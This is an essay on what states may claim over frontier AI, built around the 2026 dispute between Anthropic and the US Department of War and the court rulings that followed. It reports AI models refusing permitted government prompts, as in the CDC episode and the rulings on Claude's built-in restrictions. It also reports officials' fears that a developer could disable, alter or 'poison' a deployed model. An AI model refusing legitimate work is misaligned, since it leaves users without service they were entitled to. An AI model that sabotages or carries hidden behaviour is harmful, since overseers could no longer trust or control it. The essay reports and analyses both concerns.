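# State claims on frontier AI and developers' loyalty to their government

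## What states claim over frontier AI, and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, and in 2026 governments began to treat them as strategic assets, more like advanced chips than ordinary software. Officials have asked to inspect these systems before release, to use them without their makers' restrictions, and to keep them from foreigners. Some have talked about the state owning part of the companies. People often confuse whether a state may rightly make such a demand with whether those who receive it are morally obliged to comply.

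### Four demands on one developer

Suppose a company of four hundred people trains a model that finds software flaws better than any human expert. The company sells access over the internet, and its terms of service forbid customers to let the model choose weapons targets without a person deciding, or to use it to sift the messages of a whole population. An official from the company's own government visits to say that her agency wants to test the model before anyone else gets it, and to use it afterwards. A month later she returns and demands that the company drop both limits, at least for the armed forces. Then she wants the company to cut off every foreign customer. On her last visit she proposes that the state take over the company.

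Her opening request is an access claim, a state's demand to use a system, inspect it or get it before others do. When she asks the developer (the company that builds the system) to drop its limits, she makes a use claim, a demand that the state decide what the system may be used for. Cutting off the foreign customers is a denial claim, a demand that a developer withhold a system from others. The takeover is an ownership claim, which can be for anything from some of the shares to the whole firm. Nationalisation is the transfer of a company or its assets from private to state ownership.

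A state may demand to test a frontier model, control its use, ban its sale abroad, or own shares in its developer, and a reason for one demand doesn't automatically justify the others. If the model can find holes in the software that runs power stations, that is some reason to let a security agency test it, but no reason to let the army use it for choosing targets. Perhaps elected officials, rather than a company's managers, should set the rules for the army. That would bear on usage restrictions (the developer's contractual or technical limits on what its system may be used for), but not on sales to foreign customers. Fear of what a hostile buyer might do with the model could support a ban on selling it abroad, which doesn't require the state to own any shares. Ownership would normally give the state access and control of use too, but the state would still need a reason to own the developer,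 and the need to test the model is a poor one if testing is possible without a purchase.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from June 2026, makes the related point that the word "nationalization" blurs the distinction between custody of a system, the authority to release it and the right to decide on its use. It also predicts that Washington will move in stages, from visibility through conditional permission to close integration with defence work, with seizure only as a last resort. That forecast may well be right, but the government would still have to justify each new step.

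Each of the imagined visits has a real counterpart. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, wanted access to "all" AI models. The Pentagon pressed the developer Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its model Claude, and the dispute went to court. A use claim can also be about how the model itself behaves. The military asked for "minimal refusal rates", according to records that Biddle obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute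 report. In early June, according to the Cairo Review, President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, having already taken one in the chipmaker Intel.

States are making claims on frontier AI now because their armed forces and security agencies want capabilities that they did not build and cannot easily replace. Anthropic's Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. In October, eight months after the government blacklisted Anthropic, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) found it still unclear whether the military had an adequate substitute. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and the press reported in June that the NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Developers also depend on the government because they want its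 business. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### What "a right" to a model could mean

On each visit the official might say that her government has a right to what it asks, which could mean several things. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different legal relations. Moral philosophers have since borrowed his distinctions.

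A person has a claim-right when someone else owes them a duty. An employee has a claim-right to her wages because her employer has a duty to pay them. (The "claim" in "access claim" is looser and means only that a state makes a demand, whether or not anyone owes it anything.) A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty to refrain. For example, anyone may pick up a shell on the beach, though nobody has to help them. A power is the ability to change what people owe or may do. A ship's captain uses one when he orders a sailor to scrub the deck, because the order gives the sailor a new duty. A person has an immunity where nobody has such a power over them. The US Congress, for instance, cannot impose a duty to kneel daily before a cross. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*.

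Hohfeld uses a shrimp salad to illustrate a bare liberty, which is the freedom to try something without a right to succeed. The salad's owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise to stay out of his way. If he eats it, he has wronged nobody. If one of the owners holds the dish so tightly that he can't, nobody has wronged him either.

Much of what states have asked of developers resembles the salad example. The access claim is the clearest case, because writers disagree about which relation it involves. According to the Cairo Review, the June executive order on frontier models created a voluntary path for developers to give the government access to a model 30 days before release. DiMolfetta likewise calls the government's new testing programme voluntary, but Fried writes that the same order "requires" early access. If the arrangement is voluntary, the government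 has a liberty to ask and the developer has a liberty to refuse. If Fried is right, the president has exercised a legal power and given developers a duty they did not have before. The Cairo Review's account is more detailed on this point and probably the better guide. But it adds that several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access from them whatever the order says, and such an expectation can get an agency access even if developers have no duty to provide it.

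Under the use claim, a government may decline to buy a model that comes with limits, and a developer may, unless some law says otherwise, decline to sell it without them. Neither liberty gives its holder a claim-right against the other party. The official therefore needs to show either that the developer owes her a waiver of its terms or that her government has the power to strike them out. Hohfeld criticized an English judge, Lord Lindley, for omitting this sort of step. Lindley went from a man's liberty to deal with whoever was willing to a general duty on everyone else not to prevent it. Hohfeld thought that such a duty might be good policy, but that somebody had to argue for it. Developers can make a similar mistake. A company's freedom to set its own terms shows only that it does no wrong in setting them. To establish that the state may not override them, the company must show that it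 has an immunity.

A denial claim can start as a request, but the state needs a power to turn it into an order. Before the order, the developer is free to sell to a firm in Lyon, and if the firm has paid, it has a claim-right to the service. The order removes that freedom and gives the developer a duty that conflicts with its promise to the firm. The June order affected more customers than its terms covered, because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, Fried reports, and so switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the restriction some weeks later, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to early government access to its future models, so the denial claim appears to have helped the government secure an access claim.

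Ownership combines all four relations. The owner of a computer has a liberty to use it, a claim-right that others keep off it, powers to lend, sell or abandon it, and an immunity against other people doing those things on her behalf. A state that buys shares from a willing seller needs only the liberty that any investor has. A state that takes a company against its will needs a power to expropriate, so the developer's immunity must have an exception. Legal systems generally allow this exception under conditions, such as those in the Takings Clause of the US Constitution. A state may have this power in law without having it morally.

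### Legitimacy and authority

Hohfeld's scheme classifies demands but doesn't determine which are good. People use the word "legitimate" to make that judgment, but it has two senses that are easy to confuse.

The descriptive sense of legitimacy comes from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its right to rule, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. The moral sense concerns whether the regime actually has that right, and in what follows legitimacy means the moral right to rule or to make a given demand. If nine citizens in ten approved of the official's takeover plan, it would be highly legitimate in Weber's sense. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the political philosopher A. John Simmons explains why such approval is not enough. Calling a state legitimate describes the state, while a survey of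 attitudes describes its subjects. If their belief were enough, a state could also make itself legitimate by indoctrinating them. Simmons still sees a use for the surveys, since belief in a regime helps explain why people obey it, and he allows that acceptance may be part of a case for a right to rule.

A decision can be legitimate in the moral sense without being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) notes that John Rawls thought institutions could be legitimate and still unjust. So the official's government might be entitled to make the demand even though it would be better not to.

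Simmons is mainly concerned with a different confusion, between justifying a state and establishing its legitimacy. Showing that it is good for a state to exist justifies the state, but establishing its legitimacy requires showing that it may command a particular person. He compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient, honest and generous to the poor, but this does not give it the right to enrol someone who never asked for a policy and send her the bill. That right would have to come from something that happened between them, which for John Locke, whose view Simmons is developing, is consent. Similarly, even if a country's security agency does a great deal of good, that does not settle whether it may give orders to the four hundred people in the imagined company.

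Simmons himself says this is a minority view. Immanuel Kant argued that nobody's rights are secure outside a state, so everyone who lives alongside others has a duty to enter one and accept its laws. On that view, the case for having states is already most of the case for obeying the existing one. Simmons replies that Kant never explains why one person's refusal to join injures neighbours who are already secure, or why a duty to enter some state becomes a duty to obey this particular one. The insurance comparison also obscures a difference between people and companies. Simmons is writing about free persons, whereas a company exists because some state lets people register one, so his argument applies more easily to the engineers and managers than to the firm.

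Authority is narrower than legitimacy, and is the power, in Hohfeld's sense, to create duties in others by commanding them. When a legitimate authority sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to 55, and they would have had a duty to keep to 50 if it had chosen 50. Philosophers call the reasons for such duties content-independent, because they depend on who gave the order, not on its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts this with the authority of a doctor, whose judgement is a reason to believe something. A state can also have de facto authority, meaning that it keeps order and most people obey because they think it has the right to command, whether or not it does.

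The June order shows why the contrast with the doctor matters. Anthropic thought the flaw in its model was minor, and the government gave no specifics in public. If officials had laid out their evidence, the company could have weighed it as it would any expert's opinion. Without the evidence, officials were asking the company either to trust a judgement it could not check or to comply because they said so.

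Even real authority has limits. The encyclopedia gives the example of a manager whose instruction settles what an employee should do at work, even if another task would be more efficient, but who may have no authority to require a dangerous or immoral task. People also disagree about whether a state's authority comes from consent, usefulness or democratic procedure.

Simmons uses "legitimacy" to mean three things together: a power to impose duties, a claim-right that people comply, and a liberty to use force if they don't. Some philosophers use the word for less. On a weaker conception, a legitimate state has only the liberty to issue its orders and enforce them. An official could then be permitted to demand a model, and even to send marshals for it, while the developer did nothing wrong by refusing. Establishing that the state may demand a model therefore may not settle whether the developer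 must comply.

### Obligation and loyalty

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the law of one's own state or, on broader accounts, to support its institutions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, a person with this duty should do what the law requires just because the law requires it. Legal obligation, by contrast, is a fact about the legal system, so an export order can legally bind a company even under a tyrant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) gives the example of taxes and traffic rules in a badly unjust country, where people have legal obligations that may carry no moral weight.

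A duty to obey the law therefore doesn't apply to much of what happened in 2026. A voluntary testing programme isn't a law, and neither is a contract that a ministry would like to renegotiate. A developer that refuses to join the programme or change the contract hasn't disobeyed anyone. If refusing is wrong, it must be because the developer owes its state some support beyond obedience, or for a reason other than political obligation.

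One candidate is loyalty, a lasting commitment to a particular person, group or institution that gives reasons to favour it over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* adds that the loyal person values the attachment for its own sake and keeps to it even when that requires sacrifice, so loyalty is judged more by conduct than by feeling. Loyalty and obligation can each exist without the other. A foreign engineer on a work visa may have a duty to obey the law of the country she lives in but feel no loyalty to it. Her colleague, born there, may turn down a better salary abroad to work on the country's defences out of loyalty, though no law requires it. People can also be loyal to things that don't deserve it, such as gangs, because the encyclopedia's definition requires that they value the attachment, not that it be valuable.

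### State, government and country

Being "loyal to one's government" could mean being loyal to the state, the government or the country. The state is the lasting set of public institutions, such as the courts, legislature, army and civil service. The government is the officials who currently run them. The country is the people, the place and the shared life that the institutions are supposed to serve.

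The distinction between an office and its holder is old. John Chrysostom drew it in the fourth century so that Christians could believe God ordained political authority without believing God had picked each ruler. Later, subjects dismayed by a corrupt king insisted that they were still loyal to the crown, partly to escape a charge of treason. Simmons draws a similar distinction about legitimacy. A legitimate state can have an illegitimate government, such as one that seized power by force. He thinks an illegitimate state cannot have a legitimate government, because it has no right to rule that it could entrust to anyone.

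Suppose the imagined company's model finds a flaw in the software that runs the country's hospitals, three weeks before an election. The minister responsible asks the company to keep quiet until the election is over. The law requires developers to report such flaws to a national security agency and tell no one else, and the agency usually takes months to act. An engineer at the company knows that attackers could find the same flaw any day. If her loyalty is to the present government, she says nothing. If it is to the state, she files the report and waits. If it is to the country, she may well warn the hospitals, against the minister's wishes and the law. Someone who thinks that a country is held together by its laws will say that warning them isn't loyal.

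## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

The US Department of War's use claim on Anthropic is the best documented of any on a frontier developer. (The Department of Defense took the name Department of War in 2025.) Two lawsuits made the emails and memos public, and Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

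### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 they have had their own version, Claude Gov. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into the department's work.

Anthropic's terms for these customers were looser than its public ones. The department could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks out a target and launches the strike by itself. These two limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. Separately, Anthropic trains its models to refuse some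 requests, such as those for help with making biological weapons.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to all the department's contracts for AI services, requiring each to include an "any lawful use" term.

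Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Much of Amodei's argument was about Claude's limits. He warned that it wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone and that, in surveillance, it might gather more about Americans than the user intended. A customer can test for such problems and decide to accept the risk. But Anthropic also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. If so, a promise to stay within the law offered little protection. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

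On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep out suppliers who might tamper with government systems. He would also stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

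A designation penalizes a developer for refusing but leaves it free to refuse, whereas an order under the Defense Production Act would have created a legal duty to supply. Lin later found it hard to believe that the government saw the same company as essential to national security and as a threat to it. The two views are not strictly inconsistent, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But an official who really expected Anthropic to sabotage its software would be unlikely to want to force the company to supply more of it. Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Act, so neither court had to decide whether the Act lets the government remove a supplier's terms.

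Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February, when Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

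### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, shortly before the 5:00 pm deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on Truth Social to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Department of War had six months to phase it out, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months, until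 the department could switch to "a better and more patriotic service".

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He thought the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations and became more hostile in the press.

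Michael later explained the "approval role" with two examples. At a meeting in December, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Such a call could only have loosened a restriction, but a military that has to call its supplier during an attack has some reason to worry. His other example, an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor questioning Claude's use in a military operation, was weaker, because Amodei had assured the department before the orders that the company had no objection.

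On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation the same day. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" in all such contracts, so OpenAI presumably accepted the term that Anthropic had refused. To protect against misuse, it seems to have relied instead on a "safety layer" that it agreed with the department. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press obtained. His word shouldn't count for much, because he was describing a rival that had just won the business his company had lost.

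The two arrangements could still differ in practice. If a customer breaks a contractual ban, the supplier has a legal complaint, even if it finds out too late to stop the use. A working technical safeguard prevents the use, but a supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses has little ground for complaint if the customer bypasses the safeguard or asks for it to be relaxed. Records that Biddle obtained show that the military wanted models that rarely refuse. Some OpenAI staff joined Google employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic.

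### Judge Lin's judgment

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had designated it under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the designation in Lin's court came under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2010 provision on the military's national security systems. The department made the other designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 federal purchasing law. Challenges to exclusions under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

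On 26 March, Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the first designation while the case continued. She did not require the department to use Claude. One outside brief had called the measures "attempted corporate murder". Lin said they might not be murder, but they would "cripple Anthropic", in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*.

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department could therefore exclude Claude under one statute while an injunction barred it from doing so under the other.

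In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, but Lin was not persuaded. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials first suggested that they were after the dispute became public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among its reasons.

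She also relied on the timing of the orders, which came the day after Amodei's public statement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had already set 27 February as the deadline, and a government that cared only about the contract might have acted on the same day. The posts' attacks on Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" support her conclusion better, as does the ban on unrelated business with contractors, which would not have made Claude safer.

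Second, she found that Anthropic had been entitled to a warning and a hearing before the government labelled it a danger. A hearing would have been useful, because the main fear in Michael's memo was mistaken. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government didn't contest this in court. It argued instead that Anthropic might one day deliver a "poisoned" version. But it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its argument rested only on distrust of the company.

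The designation also violated section 3252. The law concerns an "adversary" who might "sabotage" or "subvert" a system, which Lin read as covering hidden attacks, not open disagreement over terms. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they were inadequate, but his letters did not do so. The wrong under secretary had prepared the risk assessment. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

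Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, holding that the company had not shown that the president exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The department could not be sure that Claude would do what the department needed.

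Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the statutes. Section 4713 covers risk from "any person", not only an adversary, including the risk that a person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. On that wording, training a model to refuse certain tasks might well count. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often interpret a catch-all phrase by the words before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words supported a different reading. The broad reading is also hard to limit to Anthropic, since other developers train their models to refuse things too. The CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's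 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what now counts as a risk.

The judges also required different amounts of evidence. Lin required some sign that Anthropic would sabotage its product, and found none, while Katsas required only reasonable doubt about whether the product would do its job. This difference affects how much weight to give an episode in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Lin thought this proved little, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. But a refusal may matter to a commander who needs software to work the first time, even if nobody meant any harm and the problem is soon fixed.

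The courts disagreed more directly on speech and fair procedure, though they were ruling on different orders. Katsas found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI. He also found that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards were enough. Lin had held that a hearing must come first unless there was real urgency.

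Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These are too few for a confident forecast, but they suggest that the September ruling may not last.

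### What the government may do, and what the judges left open

While both rulings stand, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and bar contractors from using it on the department's work, but it may not bar them from dealing with Anthropic in their other business. Other agencies may choose different suppliers in the ordinary way, but may not cut Anthropic off to carry out the president's order. Neither ruling gives the government the power to make Anthropic supply Claude on the government's terms.

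*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Katsas's statement in the opinion that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Katsas was ruling on whether the department could exclude a product, not on whether it could dictate a company's terms of sale, though the line could be read more broadly to mean that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses AI. Lin protected Anthropic's freedom to defend its two limits in public. She did not decide whether those limits were good, or whether surveillance that the law permits can still be wrong.

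The judges also didn't settle how much pressure a state may put on a developer that refuses it. American courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. Lin held that it had been governing here, because an unhappy customer doesn't need to frighten other companies. This distinction is useful morally as well as legally, but it doesn't fully answer the question. A government is such a large customer that taking its business elsewhere can put heavy pressure on a developer, even if no official means to punish anyone.

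Hegseth's accusation of betrayal raises the question of whether Anthropic owed its government, or its country, anything beyond what it had agreed to in writing. Neither court had to decide that question.

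## What gives a state the right to command a developer

Both courts assumed that the American government has a general right to make rules for a company like Anthropic, and asked only whether officials had acted within the law. Political philosophers debate whether governments have such a right. Some defenders base it on the consent of the governed, and others on democratic procedure or a duty to support just institutions. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, based it on how much better people act when they follow an authority's directions. The basis matters to developers because it also limits what officials may order.

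### Consent

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke wrote that people are by nature "free, equal, and independent", so nobody comes under another's political power "without his own consent". This consent works like a promise, in that someone who consents to a government takes on a duty to obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) contrasts it with consent to surgery, where the patient permits the operation but takes on no duty to go through with it.

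Locke thought that people agree to form one community and that the majority then decides for all of them, so they don't have to agree to each law. If everyone could still pick which decrees to follow, he argued, the agreement would mean nothing. The imagined company therefore can't object to an export order merely because it never agreed to that order. But Locke also held that consent cannot empower a government to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects, so nobody could have given an official the power to ruin one company to frighten the others.

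Few people have ever consented to obey their state, which makes it difficult to base the state's authority on consent. Joseph Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, recalls doing anything like this only once, when he took an oath as a conscript under threat of court martial, and he didn't think it bound him. Locke answered that people consent tacitly by enjoying a country's benefits, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway". David Hume compared such a person to a man carried onto a ship against his will, who stays aboard because the alternative is to jump into a stormy sea. His staying doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

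Hume's comparison doesn't quite settle the matter, since a soldier who surrenders to save his life has still promised to stop fighting. Simmons's objection is harder to answer. He argues that when a chairman asks for objections, silence counts as agreement only if everyone understands that it does, and if objecting is easy and doesn't have serious consequences. Hardly anyone lives in their native country under those conditions.

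Companies come closer to meeting Simmons's conditions. The founders of the imagined company registered it in a country they chose, knowing that the country's company law would apply. They presumably accepted that law and the ordinary ways of changing it, which is much less than accepting whatever an official might later want. If the company then signs a contract to supply the army under two usage restrictions, both parties have consented to those terms. A denial claim can even weaken the argument from consent, because once the government forbids the company to move its model abroad, staying in the country no longer shows that the company consents.

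### Democratic authority

Under consent theory, a person can refuse to be subject to the state's authority, even if she does so only to avoid paying tax. The democratic view gives her a vote instead of a veto. The philosopher Thomas Christiano developed it in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument. People who share courts, property law and public services have to settle on one set of rules for them, although they disagree about what justice requires. A procedure that gives each person an equal vote and a fair chance to argue treats them all as equals, and they can see that it does. They couldn't see this if the rules simply followed one theory of justice, because many of them would think the theory wrong. Anyone who disregards the result of the vote puts her own judgement above everyone else's, and she wrongs her fellow citizens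 even if her policy was the better one.

Suppose the legislature requires every developer to submit its models for testing, and the managers of the imagined company think this a waste of time. They argued against the law and lost. If they ignore it, they are using their control of a company to take more say over the law than other citizens have.

Officials don't automatically share the assembly's democratic authority. Christiano holds that the assembly's decisions have authority of their own, while the executive is an instrument for carrying them out. On this view, a minister's order has only as much democratic authority as the legislation behind it. Electing a president does little to change this, because voters choose a president for a whole programme and rarely vote on a particular order. If Judge Lin was right that one designation of Anthropic exceeded the statute behind it, that designation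 had no democratic authority.

Equality also limits what the legislature may demand. If it ordered the company to identify the opposition's supporters so that officials could stop them from voting, it would destroy the equality that makes its decisions binding. Mass surveillance that leaves everyone's vote intact is a harder case, because people who know that the government reads their messages may stop organising against it.

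Critics ask why a fair procedure should take priority over other demands of justice. An engineer who refuses to work on a weapon because she believes it will kill bystanders isn't just trying to get her own way. Christiano answers that people, including the engineer, are biased and make mistakes, so they all need a way of settling disputes that visibly treats them fairly. This is a good answer for disputes about testing rules, but a weaker one when the majority's mistake would kill people, particularly people who had no vote.

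### The natural duty to support just institutions

Some philosophers try to defend consent as the basis of state authority by asking what people would agree to if they were rational and well informed. But then the authority rests on the reasons for agreeing, and one might as well appeal to them directly. John Rawls did so in 1971, when he argued that everyone has a natural duty to "support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us". Natural duties, such as the duty not to injure strangers, bind people whether or not they have agreed to them.

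Massimo Renzo defends such a duty on the ground that people who live near each other without common rules endanger one another. In his version, accepting those rules is more a way to stop threatening the neighbours than a favour to them. This fits the imagined company rather well, because its model can find security flaws in the software that runs hospitals. If the company alone decides who may use the model, it is taking risks with other people's lives.

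Even so, Simmons's objection to Kant also applies here, because a duty to support just institutions may not explain why the company should obey this particular state. Simmons argued that an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers could not bill people who never joined, and neither could the insurance company in his other comparison. Jeremy Waldron replied that justice requires somebody to settle disputes among people who live side by side, but doesn't require such an institute.

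Waldron's reply deals with the institute but not with Simmons's example of one state annexing part of another. Suppose a neighbouring country seized the region where the company works and governed it just as the old state had, and just as fairly. Most people would deny that the new officials had acquired a right to give orders there. Defenders of the natural duty answer that real annexations bring violence and injustice. Anna Stilz thinks that something would be missing even without these, because political institutions have to reflect the judgements and priorities of the people who live under them. If she is right, a state's right to command depends partly on democracy or consent, and not on the natural duty alone.

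Allen Buchanan asks less of a state than Rawls does. He uses the weaker conception of legitimacy, under which a state may enforce orders that its subjects have no duty to obey, and he requires such a state to be minimally just.

Natural-duty arguments also limit the state to what its necessary tasks require. Elizabeth Anscombe argued that those who have a necessary task have a right to what they need to perform it. If an agency has to protect power stations and can't do so without testing the model, it may test the model. The army can use the same reasoning to remove the company's limits only if it couldn't otherwise defend the country. Officials have to show such a need, since legal systems keep working despite a good deal of disobedience.

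### Raz's service conception

Raz thought that authorities earn their position by helping the people they direct do what they already have reason to do. According to his normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate over a person if she is likely to act more in line with the reasons that already apply to her by treating its directives as binding than by working out for herself what those reasons require. These include moral reasons, so an investment adviser who makes a client richer by steering her into a business that uses slaves fails the test.

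When the thesis is satisfied, the directive replaces the person's own judgement. If she reopened the question each time, she would lose the benefit of having an authority. Raz makes an exception for decisions that people should make for themselves even if they would decide less well, such as whom to befriend.

Suppose the army wants to use the imagined company's model to plan attacks on an enemy's air defences. Officials see intelligence that the engineers never see, and the engineers have watched the model fail thousands of times. These invented figures give the share of past cases in which each group judged correctly:

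| Question | Officials | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the army need the model for this task? | 90% | 60% |
| Will the model fail dangerously at it? | 55% | 85% |

Whether it is right to order engineers to work on air defences before commercial projects depends only on military need. Obeying the order raises the engineers' chance of being right from 60 to 90 per cent, so the officials have authority over them on this question. The officials have no authority to order a safeguard removed on the grounds that the model is reliable enough without it. That judgement depends on how the model fails, and obeying would lower the engineers' chance of being right from 85 to 55 per cent.

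Many orders depend on judging both the need and the failures correctly. If errors in the two judgements are independent, the officials get both right in 49.5 per cent of cases (0.90 × 0.55) and the engineers in 51 per cent (0.60 × 0.85). If the officials judge the need and the engineers judge the failures, both judgements are right in 76.5 per cent of cases (0.90 × 0.85).

This is why, on Raz's account, authority varies with the subject of the order and the person who receives it. In his example, the law has no authority on drug safety over the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals, though it does over nearly everyone else. An accountant at the imagined company knows little about air defences or the model, and would do well to follow the officials about the need and the engineers about the failures.

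Authority can also grow or shrink as each side learns what the other knows. Suppose the officials test the model for three months and learn to judge its failures correctly 88 per cent of the time. They now judge both the need and the failures correctly in 79 per cent of cases, and the engineers would do better to follow them on both. An access claim can therefore help create the authority behind a later use claim. If the officials instead shared their intelligence, the engineers would get better at judging the need and have less reason to defer.

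Nobody has such figures for real disputes. Officials may exaggerate what the army needs, and a developer that declares itself the expert is judging its own case, often with money at stake. Raz thought that human fallibility calls for caution, which in some matters means accepting an authority and in others means rejecting one.

### When everyone has to do the same thing

Officials who know less than a developer can still have authority over it when many people need to act together. Raz gives the example of a beauty spot that barbecues are ruining. One visitor who goes without a barbecue achieves nothing, but a ban may stop enough people that each one's restraint makes a difference.

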